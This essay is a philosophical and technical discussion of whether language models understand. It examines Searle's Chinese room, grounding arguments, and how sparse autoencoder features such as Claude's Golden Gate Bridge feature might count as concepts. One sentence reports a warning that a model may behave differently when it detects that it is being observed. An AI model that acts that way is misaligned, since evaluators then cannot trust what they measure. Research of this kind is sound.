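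Friedman and Duede take their example for intention from Claude, Anthropic's model, writing a rhyming couplet. Researchers found internal features for possible final words, and these features influence the earlier words in the line. Iwan Williams noticed that when the model has settled on "hat", the rival "cat" still affects how it writes the line. He took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that goes with human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a Plan B and choose their Plan A partly to leave Plan B open. The same finding supports both readings, and they think that choosing between them requires looking more widely at how the system behaves.

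They draw on a similar argument in neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would discover flight. Krakauer and colleagues also discuss weakly electric fish, which change their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other. Scientists mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish catch prey that prey produce narrower signals. When they then used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

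Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour and test it severely. They take the term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, for whom a test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. They say testers should vary a model's training, standing instructions and tools, as well as the kind of prompt and the conversation so far. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them make related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the question.

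This is a strong objection to attributing a belief on the basis of one probe, but a weaker one to internal evidence in general. Researchers can read a probe while they vary the stakes, and the work on electric fish did eventually uncover a mechanism. Friedman and Duede themselves think that interpretability is worth pursuing. Their preferred evidence also leaves some of the same questions open, because the plastics experiment doesn't show whether the models believed what they said, accepted it or merely went along with the conversation. Friedman and Duede say that its results need no mention of genuine belief. That is fair if the aim is to decide how far to trust a model after a long discussion, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands. They also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

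The argument applies more strongly to some of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers than to others. The network that adds modulo 113 has so few possible inputs that researchers can check its behaviour on every one. A feature in a large model can be active in an unlimited range of texts, and researchers label it based on the few they have examined.

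## The view that no internal structure is enough by itself

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle denied that any findings about a program's behaviour or internal workings could show that it understands. Most of the philosophers who judge by behaviour and the researchers who look inside models think the right findings could show this, though they disagree about where to look for them. If Searle was right, interpretability researchers could map every feature and circuit in a language model without coming any closer to showing that it understands.

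### The Chinese room

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who speaks only English sits in a locked room. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes of the characters in an English rule book that tells him which shapes to write in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle pointed out that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program. If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

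Searle later set out the argument in steps:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols according to their shape is not sufficient for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, although the English speaker can't tell that it does.

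Other critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies those neurons, and said neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. This matters for interpretability because the pipes reproduce the speaker's internal organisation in far more detail than any researcher expects to find in a language model.

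Suppose the rule book in Searle's Chinese room contains a language model's weights, and the man inside does the multiplications by hand. A researcher circles the numbers in his papers that make up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Without her label, he can't know that they concern a bridge. Searle would say that she has found more symbols, and that "Golden Gate Bridge" is her interpretation of them.

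An objection based on a model's features or algorithms would therefore have to refute step 3, since a circuit is itself a formal procedure and so is consistent with step 1. Refuting step 3 requires showing that certain kinds of formal organisation are sufficient for content, and finding that organisation in a model doesn't show this. One could instead accept every step and deny that a trained model is *only* a program, since it also has a history and connections to the world. Searle's conclusion leaves this possibility open because it is about what running a program achieves by itself.

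### Learning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than Searle's because it concerns what a system can learn from a certain kind of data. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to answer telegraph messages from the patterns in them, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, language models cannot learn meaning because their training contains no link between language and the world.

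In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for older AI systems. He imagined someone who knows no language at all trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

To answer this view, an internal feature would have to be evidence against the premise that a system trained only on text can represent only text. Such evidence is hard to get. Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge share a vocabulary, so a feature that tracks this pattern of words could be active for the same texts as a feature that represents the bridge, and a probe can't distinguish the two.

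Adding images doesn't automatically help. Searle discussed a robot with a camera and said the camera would only give the man in the room more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reject Bender and Koller's conclusion but agree that training on images is not sufficient to connect a model's internal states with the world, and they think it isn't necessary either.

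### Meaning from relations between concepts

The most direct way to attack Searle's step 3 is to claim that meaning consists in relations inside the system. Millière and Buckner describe a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. On this view, such words get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and text is a rich source of evidence about those relations.

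If this is right, the links that Beckmann and Queloz count as part of a concept, such as the link from "cat" to "mammal", would help give the concept its meaning. But Ned Block, who helped develop the view, questioned whether a concept's role *is* its meaning or only helps determine it. His version also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. The view also fits abstract concepts like "justice" better than concrete ones like "coconut". A sceptic can grant that the model has all the links between concepts and still object that, as in Harnad's dictionary, they only connect symbols to other symbols.

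### Meaning from a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead for what connects a model to the world. Beckmann and Queloz borrow their argument when they say that training gives a network's internal states their functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding". An internal state may be linked to sensory or motor states, to other words, to the common ground between speakers, to a body of knowledge, or to the thing it refers to. They argue that only the last kind, referential grounding, answers the objection.

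An internal state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. The second condition makes error possible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a brain state that is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and the frog could never be wrong. But if the state persisted because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

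Language models plausibly meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text interacted with the world. The second is harder to meet, because predicting the next token rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely heavily on later training, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for factual accuracy. If training favours an internal state because it contributes to true answers about a bridge, that state acquires the function of carrying information about the bridge.

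This reply assumes that a history of selection can determine what a state is about. Searle would have rejected that, because he thought functions exist only relative to an observer's interests. On his view, evolution explains why hearts pump blood, but we call pumping their function because we value survival.

The reply also assumes that human ratings select for truth. Suppose every rater believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training will reward "Sydney", and a sceptic can conclude that training selects for agreement with the raters. A defender can answer that children also learn geography from adults who are sometimes wrong, and that raters mostly approve of true answers because they know the facts. This answer works better for capital cities than for subjects on which the raters are guessing.

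Interventions show what a feature does now. To show that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has the function of tracking the bridge, researchers would also have to study the training and find out why the feature survived. The feature probably forms while the model is learning to predict text, and later training may leave it much as it was.

The reply also limits what interpretability can prove. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one produced by ordinary training and the other by chance from a random number generator. They run the same program and contain the same features and circuits, but on this account only the first has states that are about anything. So the reply answers Bender and Koller, but it implies that Searle was right that running the program is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything, and they doubt that grounded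 internal states would be enough for understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

### Meaning from structure that the model uses

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) considers whether a language model could represent the world roughly as a map does. Two structures correspond when the relations within one preserve the relations within the other. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the links between cells mirror the layout of the area. In some models of route-planning, the rat's brain uses these links to find the shortest path.

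A correspondence between a system's internal states and something in the world isn't enough for representation, because it can arise by chance. Distances between a frog's brain states might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog isn't representing asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing has to be causally sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success has to depend on how closely those relations match the thing represented.

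There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, one step turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the model's activations. When they added the same numbers in other contexts, "China" became "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams treats the result as suggestive.

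Success is more complicated because it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams also settles this by looking at training. A model trained only to predict text has the task of producing probable words, while one trained on people's ratings of its accuracy can have the task of giving true answers. Even the first model might use an internal map of real capitals to find probable words, or it might rely on word statistics alone.

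He proposes an experiment to find out which. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the patterns in which words occur together. The two differ for countries where people mention a bigger city more often than the capital, as they probably do with Sydney in Australia and Lagos in Nigeria. If matching the real capitals improves the model's performance more, the model is exploiting a correspondence with the world.

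The nearest existing experiment used probes to read cities' latitude and longitude from two models' activations. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the country a city is in. But the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had only learned to predict text. They also didn't test the rival explanation from word statistics. Othello-GPT is a cleaner case, but it only models a board game.

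Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world in this way, but that nobody has yet shown they do. He assumes the structural account of representation for the sake of argument, so a sceptic can reject that account. A sceptic can also hold that meaning depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the leading naturalistic theories of representation, but they largely set aside views that tie meaning to consciousness, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could meet their requirements.

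### Whether anything could change the sceptic's mind

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro criticised sceptics who can accept every finding without changing their verdict. They start out convinced that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent, so when it does something that would count as evidence of intelligence in anyone else, they call it imitation. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poetry Thomas Jefferson dismissed by saying that religion had produced her but "could not produce a poet".

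Gilestro accepts some doubt, but he asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their verdict, to choose something a test could detect, and to apply the same standard to people and animals. If a supposedly missing property makes no observable difference, any evidence is equally likely with or without it and so can't count either way.

Bender and Koller's objection meets this demand fairly well. They say that models lack a link between words and things, and experiments like the one Williams proposes would bear on that claim. Gilestro himself lists grounding among the doubts that evidence could in principle address. His clearest example of someone who fails to meet the demand is Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence requires engaging with meanings and that language models process only form, which implies that models aren't intelligent. Gilestro complains that Floridi never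 says what would show that a model was engaging with meanings.

Searle's argument looks similar, but Gilestro leaves it out of his table of verdicts. He thinks the systems reply largely defuses it, and adds that brains understand things although no single neuron does. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the man's lack of understanding that the whole room lacks it, but it doesn't refute step 3, which applies to a whole program as much as to its parts.

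The charge of closed-mindedness would be partly unfair to Searle. Gilestro is writing about intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments. Searle could grant the room that capacity, and Gilestro accepts that someone can consistently do so while denying that the room understands. Searle also regarded brains as machines and said that an artificial machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. And he argued for the step that Floridi assumes, by pointing out that the man in the room can compare his incomprehension of Chinese with his understanding of English.

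But only the man can make that comparison, and nobody can make it for the room or a neural network. Searle often said that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. We can check for water without relying on the simulation, but he offered no similar check for understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that he left the notion unexplained. He said that a machine with the causal powers of a brain would change his verdict, but he didn't say which powers those are or how anyone could detect them in something other than a brain.

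## Whether a learned feature amounts to having a concept

Philosophers who write about concepts are more specific than Searle about what they would look for, and researchers can test several of these conditions on a neural network. Beckmann and Queloz need at least some of the conditions to hold, because their first tier depends on the claim that a feature does for a language model roughly what a concept does for a person. Most of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders.

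### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every feature in a large set, z = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in the network, and adjust the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

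loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term in the autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number researchers choose. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every text, too many for anyone to interpret, while a very large λ would make it switch off every feature and reconstruct nothing.

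Ideally the penalty would count the active features. As Barez and colleagues explain, a count gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so researchers penalise total strength instead. They also fix the length of every feature's direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. The penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true strength is 10 and the penalty's weight λ is 2, the loss is (10 − z)² + 2z, where z is the strength the autoencoder assigns, and it is lowest at z = 9. Newer designs avoid this distortion. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

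The penalty can even favour features that the model doesn't have. Suppose a layer represents "red" and "car" as two perpendicular directions, and a text about a red car activates both with strength 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct this activation exactly from two features, at a penalty of 2λ, or from a single "red car" feature that points along the diagonal and has strength √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature if there is room for it.

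### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, and extracted millions of features. One of them, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, was active even for loose descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF".

A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to such phrases. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the team therefore also tested whether the feature was specific, and found that it was. A specific feature reaches its strongest activations only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present, although it may be weakly active for similar bridges or other San Francisco sights.

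The team then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model replied that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. The altered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its towers. It also steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude.

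Other features in the same model were more abstract, such as one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Researchers have since found similar features elsewhere. Tarng and colleagues (2025) described one for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)", and to code that draws eyes. Barez and colleagues also list Gemma Scope 2 (2025), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which lets researchers outside Google examine features of a newer model.

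### Recognising the same thing again

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that having a concept of something involves being able to recognise it as the same thing in different encounters and under different descriptions. Someone with this ability can apply what they learn by looking at the Moon to "Earth's natural satellite".

Features meet this condition well. The eye feature is particularly good evidence, because a smiley's colon and a line of drawing code share no vocabulary with the word "eye".

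Experiments without autoencoders also provide evidence. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word. Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word about 80% of the time after one worked example and about 89% after 24. The researchers also gave the model a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, then asked about that description again. With no other examples, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, so it wasn't simply copying what it had just read. But Xu and colleagues studied whole activations, so the recognition could depend on many features at once.

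Researchers can inspect the examples that activate a feature most strongly to learn whether it is right when it responds, but not how often it fails to respond when it should. Models are also likely to miss some distinctions. Beckmann and Queloz point out that training teaches a model to tell two things apart only if the difference helps it predict text. If people wrote about two village bridges in the same way, training would not push a model to develop a separate feature for each.

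A harder test would use a look-alike, such as the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also an orange-red suspension bridge. Researchers could describe each bridge without naming it or its city and check which descriptions activate the feature. They could also test whether information carries over from one description to another. For example, the model could read that "the orange bridge in San Francisco" is closed today and then answer a question about "the Art Deco span across the Golden Gate". If removing the feature broke only this connection, the feature would be playing the role Millikan describes.

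### Being used by the system

A feature could correlate with the appearance of a bridge in the input without affecting the model's behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz therefore adopt a requirement from the philosophers Yetman and Iwan Williams. To represent the bridge, a feature must causally influence the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's success.

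The steering experiment shows that the feature has effects, but not, as Beckmann and Queloz claim, that it is a causal lever "that the system actively exploits". The researchers themselves set the feature to ten times its maximum in normal use, and the model's answers got worse. Because the requirement is about success, the relevant evidence is what the feature contributes at ordinary strength when the model gets things right.

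Barez and colleagues list three checks for such a claim. A feature is necessary if removing it makes the concept disappear from the model's responses. It is sufficient if activating it alone produces the relevant behaviour. It is specific if its effects match the concept and nothing else. Golden Gate Claude demonstrates something close to sufficiency. To test necessity and specificity, researchers could remove the feature and ask the model about the Golden Gate Bridge, other bridges and unrelated subjects. The feature would pass both checks if only the answers about the Golden Gate Bridge got worse.

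Even then, the researchers might have removed something that merely accompanies the bridge in most texts. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's (2023) argument that one established technique for erasing information from activations can't separate the intended property from others that accompany it.

Newer tools come closer to showing how a model normally uses its features. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs a perceptron layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for the original model by replacing every perceptron layer with transcoder features that can also contribute to later layers. For any one text, researchers keep the original attention patterns and add a correction for the remaining error, so that the stand-in's activations match the original's exactly. They can then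 trace which features, at their normal strengths, led to a particular word. A larger correction means that the features leave more of the computation unexplained.

### Links to other concepts

If meaning depends on relations between concepts, having the concept of a bachelor requires linking it to "unmarried". Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues illustrate the idea with fractions in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. A computer that has only whole numbers can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two such pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The first number in a pair is the numerator only because of how the rule treats it. Similarly, a direction in a language model wouldn't mean "bachelor" on its own, so researchers would have to look at what the rest of the network does with it.

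Xu and colleagues found that models organise concepts in a stable way. They gave LLaMA3-70B different sets of worked examples and, for each set, measured how similar its activations were for every pair of concepts. The pattern of similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120, and the pattern after 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97. The similarities also agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how alike two concepts are (a correlation of 0.78), and much better than those from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers (0.46).

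However, similarity is weaker than inference. "Married" and "unmarried" occur in similar sentences, so "bachelor" may be close to both, although it implies only "unmarried". Inference also has a direction, since every bachelor is unmarried but many unmarried people aren't bachelors.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Robert Brandom's theory of meaning, which is based on inference and the norms that govern it, suits language models better than the theory that a word's meaning is its distribution in text. They acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and the way models compute, and call for more empirical work. Their argument draws on how models are designed and trained, and doesn't show that any particular feature supports the right inferences.

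Steering could provide evidence on whether a learned feature amounts to having a concept. Researchers could activate a "bachelor" feature while a model reads a text about someone called Sam that doesn't use the word, then check whether features for "man" and "unmarried" become active later and whether the model denies that Sam has a wife. Activating "unmarried" alone shouldn't make the model conclude that Sam is a man.

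A second experiment would be needed to separate meanings, which belong to Beckmann and Queloz's first tier, from facts, which belong to the second. Both kinds of link are learned weights, and nothing in a weight shows that it is part of a definition. The difference might show in how the model handles fiction. A model should accept a novel in which Marie Curie becomes a lawyer and still treat her as Curie, but it should object to or reinterpret a novel in which a bachelor has a wife.

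### Free recombination

Gareth Evans held that thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. Anyone who can think that Ann is happy and that Ben is tall can also think that Ann is tall and that Ben is happy. He called this the generality constraint and exempted combinations that make no sense.

Features seem well suited to combining concepts because they add. A sentence about the tall, symmetric, pyramid-shaped peak of the Matterhorn can activate a feature for each of these properties at once, and any combination of features can be summed in an activation. But addition alone loses information about who did what. The features for "dog", "cat" and "chase" have the same sum whether the dog chases the cat or the cat chases the dog.

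Piantadosi and colleagues describe ways around this problem. One is tensor product coding, which multiplies the vector for each role by the vector for whatever fills it. The two chases then come out differently:

chaser ⊗ dog + chased ⊗ cat ≠ chaser ⊗ cat + chased ⊗ dog

These codes show that lists of numbers can carry structured thoughts, but because researchers designed them by hand, they leave open whether language models use anything similar. There is some indirect evidence that models keep track of structure. Xu and colleagues found that scrambling the word order of a description made their models worse at finding the word it described.

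Sceptics trace their doubts to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic and that neural networks don't explain why. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni responded in 2023 with a transformer trained to work out the rules of many small invented languages from a few examples each. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) tested that network again in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. In its worst test language it answered 41% of the questions correctly, partly because it confused the words for doing something twice and doing it three times. They also found that 179 of the 200 test languages combined their operations in ways that had already occurred in training, so the network could have succeeded by recalling familiar patterns.

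That network was small and specialised, so a large language model might not make the same mistakes. But the mistakes show why average scores are weak evidence that a system has a concept. A system that understands "three times" in one sentence but not in the next has the patchy competence that Evans's constraint rules out.

Autoencoders make this condition harder to test because they are biased towards combined features. An autoencoder might learn features for "red car" and "red dress" but no separate feature for "red", even if the model itself has one. To test the model, researchers could take two features that almost never occur together, such as wormholes and weddings, and activate both at ordinary strength. They could then ask questions that depend on each feature and on how the two are related.

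### Correct and incorrect application

It must be possible to misapply a concept, as when someone mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark. Beckmann and Queloz suggest two ways language models might meet this condition. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge whether an application is right, and people judge models' answers during training and afterwards. Others require the internal state to have the function of representing something, and Beckmann and Queloz think training can give it that function.

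They also suggest that Golden Gate Claude misapplied a concept when it described itself as a bridge. This is a poor example, because the researchers had forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature on. A better one would be an error in normal use, such as the feature becoming strongly active for a text about the bridge in Lisbon. But the same activations would fit two descriptions of that case. Either the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge and activated in error, or it represented orange suspension bridges all along and is working correctly.

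On some accounts, a feature can fail to match a human concept but cannot misapply its own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. A feature's own concept is then whatever activates it, even if those examples seem to be a jumble for which people have no word. This definition works well for measuring the gap between a feature and a human concept.

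Judgement by other people applies most clearly to a model's words. A user who points out that the bridge is in Lisbon is correcting an answer, and it takes a further step to say that a feature was in error. One way to examine that step is to change the evidence partway through a text. The text could describe an orange suspension bridge and mention only in its last sentence that it crosses the Tagus. If the Golden Gate feature is active early on but gives way to one for the Lisbon bridge after that sentence, and the model withdraws what it said earlier, then the system as a whole treats the first identification as a mistake. Behavioural tests in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it provide evidence about the same condition without examining the model's internals.

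### Whether the features belong to the model

All of these tests assume that the autoencoder has found something in the model. Critics suspect that many features come from the tool.

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its size. A small one may have a single feature for "bank", which splits into "river bank" and "investment bank" in a larger one. This split is often an improvement, but a larger autoencoder can also produce several features that each respond to the same word in slightly different contexts. Researchers have no agreed way to decide when to stop enlarging it.

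Absorption is more damaging to the claim that features unify many cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one feature can then activate in place of two. A feature can therefore look like a general rule while missing cases that nobody thought to check. Researchers can find absorption by training a probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe detects the property but the feature doesn't activate.

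Which features an autoencoder learns also depends on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones tend to vary. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may hardly ever be active.

Such instability has a theoretical reason, which is that activations may have more than one equally good explanation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this problem in general terms. In its simplest example, a layer shows only two patterns, U and V, each half of the time. One explanation is that there are two concepts, each present half of the time, and one always produces U and the other always produces V. Another is that concept A is present three quarters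 of the time and produces U in two thirds of those cases and V in the rest, while concept B is present in the remaining quarter and always produces V. This also gives U half of the time, because ¾ × ⅔ = ½. But V identifies a concept for certain under the first explanation, while under the second it is equally likely to come from A or B. Collecting more activations wouldn't help decide between them. The paper works out what researchers have to assume about the concepts, and about how concepts produce activations, for there to be a single answer. For autoencoders, one sufficient assumption is that the true directions are close to right angles to one another, but Barez and colleagues think that large language models probably violate it.

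Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still found features that looked interpretable. This is perhaps the most awkward finding for the view that a learned feature amounts to having a concept. A likely explanation is that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network gives every occurrence of "bridge" the same starting numbers, so an autoencoder can easily find a direction for "bridge" in the network's later activations.

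Even a stable feature may not fit its label. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of fit. A feature *detects* a concept if it is active for all the concept's examples, whatever else activates it. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive for everything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the match also holds in the rest of the activation space, including regions where there are no data yet. Naming a feature after its strongest examples doesn't establish even that it detects the concept. In one of their illustrations, three features respond to tigers, and one of them also responds to cars. A search for features that respond to tigers would find that one, but examining everything that activates it would give the label "tiger or car".

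Zhang and colleagues also prove that some concepts can't match any combination of features of the basic kind. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Suppose the activations for the Golden Gate Bridge lie in the middle of those for all other bridges. No single boundary can isolate them, but several features together can enclose them. The concept "bridges other than the Golden Gate" would then be a region with a hole. No finite number of flat boundaries can enclose that region while leaving out the hole, so a larger autoencoder wouldn't solve this.

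### How defenders can reply

Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a set of features by how well it helps them explain, predict and control a model. They reject the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. In neuroscience, a neuron's firing is a single event at one level and the opening and closing of many ion channels at another, and both descriptions are correct. Likewise, "bank" and "river bank" could both be good features, for different purposes.

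This is a good answer to splitting, but it raises a problem for Beckmann and Queloz, whose definition of conceptual understanding requires a single feature. If a larger autoencoder splits the Golden Gate Bridge feature into one for photographs and one for travel guides, whether the model meets the definition depends on the autoencoder's size. Beckmann and Queloz could instead identify a concept with a family of related directions that have similar effects. That fits the evidence better, because broad groups of features seem to recur across training runs more reliably than individual features.

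The argument from random networks is weaker against evidence from interventions than against evidence from labels. A network with random weights has no competent behaviour for its features to explain, so they would fail the test of use. But the random-network result does undermine using the texts that activate a feature as evidence that the model has learned a concept. Researchers can also use a random network as a control, running their analysis on it to see how much of their original finding also appears there.

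Researchers are also improving autoencoders. One group adjusted a language model and its autoencoder together while keeping the feature directions at right angles, which gives every activation a unique decomposition. But the result describes the adjusted model, and the original may not have had the same features. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of autoencoder and reporting which features are stable. They also recommend probes or other supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Beckmann and Queloz can use such methods too, since they cite probes that found directions for longitude, latitude and sentiment. But with these methods, researchers find only the concepts they thought to look for.

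The evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore fairly good for recognition, partial for use, and mostly indirect for the other three conditions.

| Condition | Evidence so far | What is still assumed | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the same thing under different descriptions | Bridge and eye features respond across languages, images and symbols; models find words from varied descriptions | The feature rarely misses a case, and information carries over between descriptions | Unnamed look-alike bridges; remove the feature and see whether a fact still carries over |
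| The system uses it | Forcing the feature on changes the model's answers | The feature helps the model succeed at its normal strength | Remove it and compare questions about this bridge, other bridges and unrelated subjects |
| Links to other concepts | Similarities between concepts are stable and resemble human ratings | The links support inferences in the right direction | Activate "bachelor" without the word and look for "unmarried"; then try the reverse |
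| Free recombination | Features can add up; hand-designed codes can record who did what; a small network failed in places | Language models combine any two concepts and keep their roles apart | Activate features that rarely occur together and swap their roles |
| Correct and incorrect use | People correct models' answers; training may give features a function | An error by the model is also an error by the feature | Give late evidence that an identification was wrong and see whether the feature and the answer both change |

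## Whether models represent the state of the world

A model could have a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and a concept of San Francisco without connecting the two. Beckmann and Queloz's second tier is about such connections, which can be stored facts or part of a situation that changes as a text goes on. The evidence on stored facts comes mostly from large language models, and the evidence on changing situations comes mostly from networks that learned a board game.

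### How a layer's weights can store a fact

Beckmann and Queloz explain factual recall with an idealised perceptron layer in which every feature has its own neuron. The layer first combines features. Suppose one neuron adds the strengths of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" and subtracts 1.5, and the layer then replaces any negative result with zero. A text about Golden Gate Park activates only "Golden Gate", at strength 1, so the neuron stays at zero. A text about the bridge activates both features, and the neuron reaches 0.5. A second set of weights then turns the neuron's value into new features, which the layer adds to the running activation:

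output = neuron's value × (0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss")

The same arithmetic works for feature directions that run across many neurons, as most do in real models.

This is still a kind of look-up, but the link starts from a feature rather than a string of words, so it should work for any description that activates the bridge feature, including one in another language. The link also ends in a feature, which later layers can use for other purposes. Researchers could test whether a particular fact is stored this way by weakening the link and asking questions that depend on it indirectly. If the model could no longer complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" but still named the right time zone and the nearest airport, it would probably hold these as separate memorised associations.

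Beckmann and Queloz cite 2023 intervention studies by Mor Geva and colleagues and by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which found that perceptron layers do most of the factual recall. These layers usually add facts at the position of the subject. In "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", they add them at "Bridge", where the model has no access to the later words that determine which fact is needed. Attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. Attention heads also recall some facts themselves. Perceptron layers can handle negation by lowering a feature's strength, for instance by suppressing "Los Angeles" when the text is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also suggest that a "year 1900" feature could block the link to San Francisco, since the bridge didn't exist then, but they know of no test of this idea.

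A correct answer can draw on more than one mechanism. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at least two pathways contribute. Words such as "plays" and "sport" strengthen features for sports in general, including basketball and football. "Michael Jordan" strongly activates "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. With invented numbers, if the general pathway adds 1 to both sports and the Jordan pathway adds 2 to basketball and subtracts 1 from football, basketball scores 3 and football scores 0.

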